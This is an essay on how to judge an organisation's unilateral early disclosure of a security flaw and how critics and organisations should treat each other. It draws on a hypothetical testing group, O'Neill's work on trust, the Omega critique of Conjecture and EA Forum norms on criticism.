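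Possible harm is easy to exaggerate in AI safety. About 8 billion people are alive, so raising the chance of human extinction by one in a million does as much expected harm as causing 8,000 deaths. By that arithmetic, giving a clumsy newspaper interview could be judged as bad as killing thousands of people, and so could declining to give one. Nobody can estimate such tiny changes in probability, or even tell whether they are increases or decreases. Critics do better to follow Hornbein's advice and name the specific harm and the steps that lead to it. In Lantern's case there are few steps, since thieves only have to read the prompt and use it.

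Lantern's act affected two million users and four testing groups, but they have different complaints. The users can accuse Lantern of being reckless with their security, but not of unilateralism, because they were never working towards a common aim with it. The testing groups can accuse it of unilateralism, and they may lose the developer's cooperation if it stops sharing information with outside testers. A simple count of the people affected would hide that loss, because the groups are a small part of the total.

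The number of other groups that could have published counts both for and against Lantern. If each of the other four independently had a 10% chance of publishing during the remaining three weeks, the prompt had a 34% chance of becoming public anyway. That makes Lantern's act somewhat less grave. But all four had the same information and had held back. Under the model of the unilateralist's curse, that was a reason for Lantern to doubt its own judgment. A defender who cites the other groups to show that publication was likely should also explain why none of them had published.

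Consultation matters because other people may know something important, such as how far a repair has got. It can mislead when an organisation asks only its friends. If critics condemn groups that ask for advice and then act against it, but excuse groups that plead ignorance because they never asked, groups will learn not to ask. Failing to consult when there was time should therefore count at least as heavily as ignoring the advice.

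### How far can others trust its author?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, objects that people endlessly discuss trust without discussing trustworthiness. Trust is a response to another party, and it is valuable to the person who gives it only if that party is trustworthy. She cites a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Such polls measure attitudes to whole professions, which may be little help in judging a particular doctor. Nor can people infer quality from popularity, since 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can all be wrong. If many people in Lantern's field distrusted it, that would likewise be weak evidence against it, especially if they had all read the same critical post.

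O'Neill recommends judging particular claims and commitments on evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Someone could reasonably trust Lantern's test results, because four other groups had found the same flaw, without trusting its promise to keep the next flaw secret. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she calls placing trust intelligently a matter of judgement, so her list is not a scoring formula.

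Most philosophical work on trust concerns individual people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Organisations are harder to judge because their staff change. If Lantern's director made the 90-day promise and has since left, her honesty is weak evidence of what her successor will do.

Honest self-description matters because outsiders often have to rely on what an organisation tells them. If Lantern's press release had said that "independent testers" had decided the public could not wait, when only Lantern had decided this, legislators might have thought that the other groups agreed. That wording would be a better reason to distrust Lantern's public statements than the publication itself. But good self-descriptions prove little. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since transparently false promises fail. Outsiders learn more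 by comparing what a group tells different audiences, or by checking its statements against documents it did not write.

Lantern also broke its own policy, which casts doubt on its consistency. Its supporters might answer that it had kept 12 earlier flaws secret for the full 90 days. That record deserves some weight, and few people would have heard of it because, as O'Neill observes, commentators tend to treat trustworthy conduct as unremarkable. But Banu's criteria for trustworthiness in *Whom Do We Trust?* are competence, responsiveness and predictability, and by predictability she means having the relevant reasons as well as being reliable. Lantern may have had nothing to gain by publishing the first 12 flaws early, in which case the thirteenth was the first test of whether it would keep its promise when breaking it was useful.

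Consistency can also mislead, because people ought to change their minds when they learn something. Omega, the anonymous critics of Conjecture, accepted this when they discussed Connor Leahy's change from publishing models to strict secrecy. But they objected that he had moved from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, since it helps outsiders predict what would change the person's mind again. If Lantern now thinks 90 days is too long, it should say so before it finds another flaw.

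A group's response to criticism is evidence of whether it will correct its mistakes. Lantern would deserve more trust if it admitted that its press release was misleading and told the other groups what it would do differently. However, a well-written apology takes little effort, and groups with good press officers write better ones. Silence is also hard to interpret. The EA Forum's moderators describe bad criticism as time-consuming to answer and "complicatedly wrong", and a small group that ignores such criticism may just be busy. A later decision that the group made differently because of criticism is more informative.

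Outside checks on leaders matter most when outsiders cannot observe them directly. O'Neill thinks accountability systems can give people an incentive to behave well and give everyone else evidence of whether they do. Some systems do neither, and she gives the example of ranking schools by exam passes, which treats marks in every subject as equivalent. She also observes that public trust has tended to fall over decades in which accountability became stricter. A board can be just as unhelpful. If three of Lantern's five board members are its employees, they can always outvote the other two, and even an independent board cannot stop a publication it only hears about afterwards. People assessing a board should therefore find out who appoints its members, what they can see and what they can stop.

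Lantern's act is some evidence about its trustworthiness, but critics can easily read too much into it. The act suggests that Lantern judges risk poorly and is willing to break a promise for political gain, but not that it invents its results. The harm alone would not show that Lantern had bad motives either, since the unilateralist's curse also affects well-meaning groups.

### What the defences excuse

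Organisations accused of acting alone often defend themselves by explaining why they acted. To excuse the action, they must also show that a careful group in the same position could reasonably have done the same thing.

Defenders often say that the organisation was open about its aims. If Lantern had announced its plan a week in advance, it could have rebutted a charge of secrecy. The warning would also have reduced the harm, because the developer could have sped up the repair and told users to remove their passwords. But the other groups would still not have agreed, and a public deadline can work as a threat. Openness therefore clears an organisation of deception and sometimes makes its act less grave, but it doesn't justify the act.

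Lantern might also say that the consensus against it was self-interested. If the two groups it consulted both receive money from the developer, Lantern could fairly give their advice less weight, but it would need evidence of bias other than the advice itself. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any critic as biased. Lantern has an interest too, because a law requiring independent testing would bring it work. If its advisers are biased, nobody impartial has checked its estimate. It could have asked the two other groups, or a security engineer with no stake in the bill. A bad consensus can excuse a group for disregarding particular objections, but rarely for going ahead without any disinterested advice.

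Urgency is a better excuse when the deadline is real and the organisation did not create it. A group that learns of a vote the night before cannot be expected to hold a month of meetings, but if Lantern had known the date for several weeks, it had time to consult all four groups. Urgency can excuse skipping a step there was no time for, but the organisation should still choose the least harmful action that meets the deadline. Lantern did not, because it had the less drastic option of demonstrating the flaw to committee members in private.

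Some defenders demand equal scrutiny of larger actors. Lantern's supporters could point out that the developer gave two million people a product that leaked passwords, yet received less criticism than the group that exposed the flaw. They may be right that this is unfair, and a critic who examines only small groups may be protecting large ones. But the developer's negligence does not excuse Lantern's decision to publish, and it made publishing more dangerous because so many people's passwords were at risk. The comparison is more relevant to penalties. A funder that cut off Lantern over this incident while investing more in the developer would need to justify treating them differently.

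### What accusers owe the accused

In *Run Posts By Orgs*, published a few months before Omega's critique, the blogger jefftk (2023) argued that critics should normally show an organisation a draft and give it about a week to respond. An organisation that gets no warning must either drop other work to reply or reply late, when most readers will never see the reply. Under jefftk's proposal, the critic does not have to change the draft or argue in private. jefftk makes exceptions for urgent matters and for critics who fear retaliation, and admits that the custom will prevent some good posts, because some people lose the motivation to write if they cannot publish straight away.

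Elizabeth, a forum user who had been wary of the custom, tried it with a post that mentioned many people and organisations. Ten of the 14 contacts had replied by the start of the next day, more than half of those within a few hours. None of them had more than a few paragraphs to check, so an organisation would probably need longer to answer a detailed accusation.

The EA Forum's moderators have since encouraged critics to contact their subjects in almost all cases and to let them publish a reply at the same time. The moderators offer to contact the subject for the critic. They describe both steps as practices rather than norms, and do not ban people who skip them.

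The custom of giving organisations notice before publishing criticism of them remains disputed. In *Arguing without warning*, dynomight treats the question as still open. One commenter on the moderators' statement argued that critics and organisations should resolve misunderstandings in public, because readers may share them. Another feared that people would argue about whether the critic had given enough notice instead of whether the criticism was right, and that critics of popular organisations would face the strictest demands. A third complained that organisations do not always keep their commitments, and said that one had promised confidentiality but then, apparently by mistake, forwarded a draft to the person the critic did not want to see it.

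Commenters saw a stronger case for advance notice when a critic alleges deliberate misconduct, unless the critic witnessed it and has reason to fear the organisation. Notice gives the organisation a chance to supply facts that an outside critic might have no way of knowing. Lantern, for example, might respond to a draft with proof that criminals were already sharing the prompt on day 68, which would make its act look much less grave.

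Critics should also disclose their interests. Suppose the person accusing Lantern works for a rival testing group that has applied for the same grant. The accusation may still be true, but readers should know that the writer had a reason to leave out favourable facts. *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (Cheng, 2025) sets out a similar rule for the forum's moderators, who should tell their colleagues about connections to the people in a dispute. The larger the conflict of interest, the stronger the case for another moderator to take the lead.

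In *An update to our policies on revealing personal information on the Forum*, Lizka (2023) asked users to check damaging rumours before sharing them, and warned that moderators might remove personal information that was probably unreliable and could seriously harm someone's reputation. One user objected that more rumours would have helped before FTX collapsed, and that many bad stories are by nature impossible to verify.

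That objection is a reason to publish some hearsay, but not to present it as fact. If each person who passes on a story has an 80% chance of getting it right, the chance that it is still accurate after three retellings is about 51%. Two reports may also come from the same witness. A critic of Lantern should therefore distinguish between what she saw, what a witness told her and what somebody told the witness. She can usually do this without naming anyone.

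The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* forbids users to reveal an anonymous person's name. But readers of an anonymous accusation have little evidence of the accuser's honesty, record or motives, which O'Neill would have them examine. In March 2023 Lizka announced that moderators would start replying to anonymous accusations that lacked evidence, to remind readers that anyone can write one. An anonymous critic needs to rely more on facts that readers can check.

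Omega said that much criticism of safety organisations circulates in private conversations that junior people never hear, and that they wanted newcomers to know about it. This is a good reason to publish, but newcomers are also the least likely to know anyone who could confirm claims from confidential sources. A named person accepted by both sides could help by examining the confidential evidence and stating publicly what it supports.

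Anonymity was also unpleasant for the critics. One of them felt that readers suspected deception and would have phrased their comments differently if they had known who they were addressing. Omega also thought they had made avoidable mistakes. They had not explained why they were writing the series, and their reviewers had more background knowledge than most readers. They planned to recruit more typical readers as reviewers for the next post.

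### Does a warning need more evidence than a recommendation?

Omega had advised people against working at Conjecture. In the comments, Marius, a reader with some doubts of his own about the company, wrote that such advice required "an extremely high bar of evidence". He had privately advised people against joining particular organisations, but always with their circumstances in mind. He thought a public warning needed more evidence because it reaches many more people, who know less about the context.

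Another commenter, Rohin, replied that he had given unconditional warnings in private on less evidence than Omega had collected. He asked whether anyone would demand much evidence from someone who publicly recommended an organisation. He expected nobody to object to a post that praised Conjecture as a great place to work without giving details.

Rohin saw some reasons to be more lenient towards recommendations, since they make it easier for new organisations to start and encourage people about their community's work. But he gave more weight to incentives. Every organisation has strong reasons to recommend itself, while people who warn against it gain nothing and often suffer for doing so. An organisation will also point out errors in the case against it, but nobody has much reason to point out errors in the case for it. He concluded that warnings should need less evidence than recommendations,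 although he would have preferred people to demand more evidence for recommendations than they do.

Marius came to agree that warnings should not need more evidence than recommendations, and that Omega's warning had been appropriate, though he would have worded it differently. He still wanted both kinds of advice to include conditions wherever these would matter to the reader. He also thought that a warning at the end of a long investigation carries more weight than a passing remark, so its author should take that into account. Rohin was glad that they had agreed, or at least come much closer.

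Rohin's point about correction is persuasive, but it applies only if the organisation can tell what it has to correct. Conjecture could dispute a judgment about its published research more easily than it could correct a report of an unspecified meeting with an unnamed official. Claims from confidential sources therefore lack the safeguard that makes a lower standard reasonable for warnings.

The two commenters were also discussing career advice, which differs from an accusation of misconduct. Lantern's critic could reasonably warn other groups not to share unfixed flaws with it, because anyone can check that it broke its 90-day policy. But to claim that Lantern published the prompt to win testing contracts, she would need evidence of its motives, such as an internal message or an account from someone present when the decision was made.
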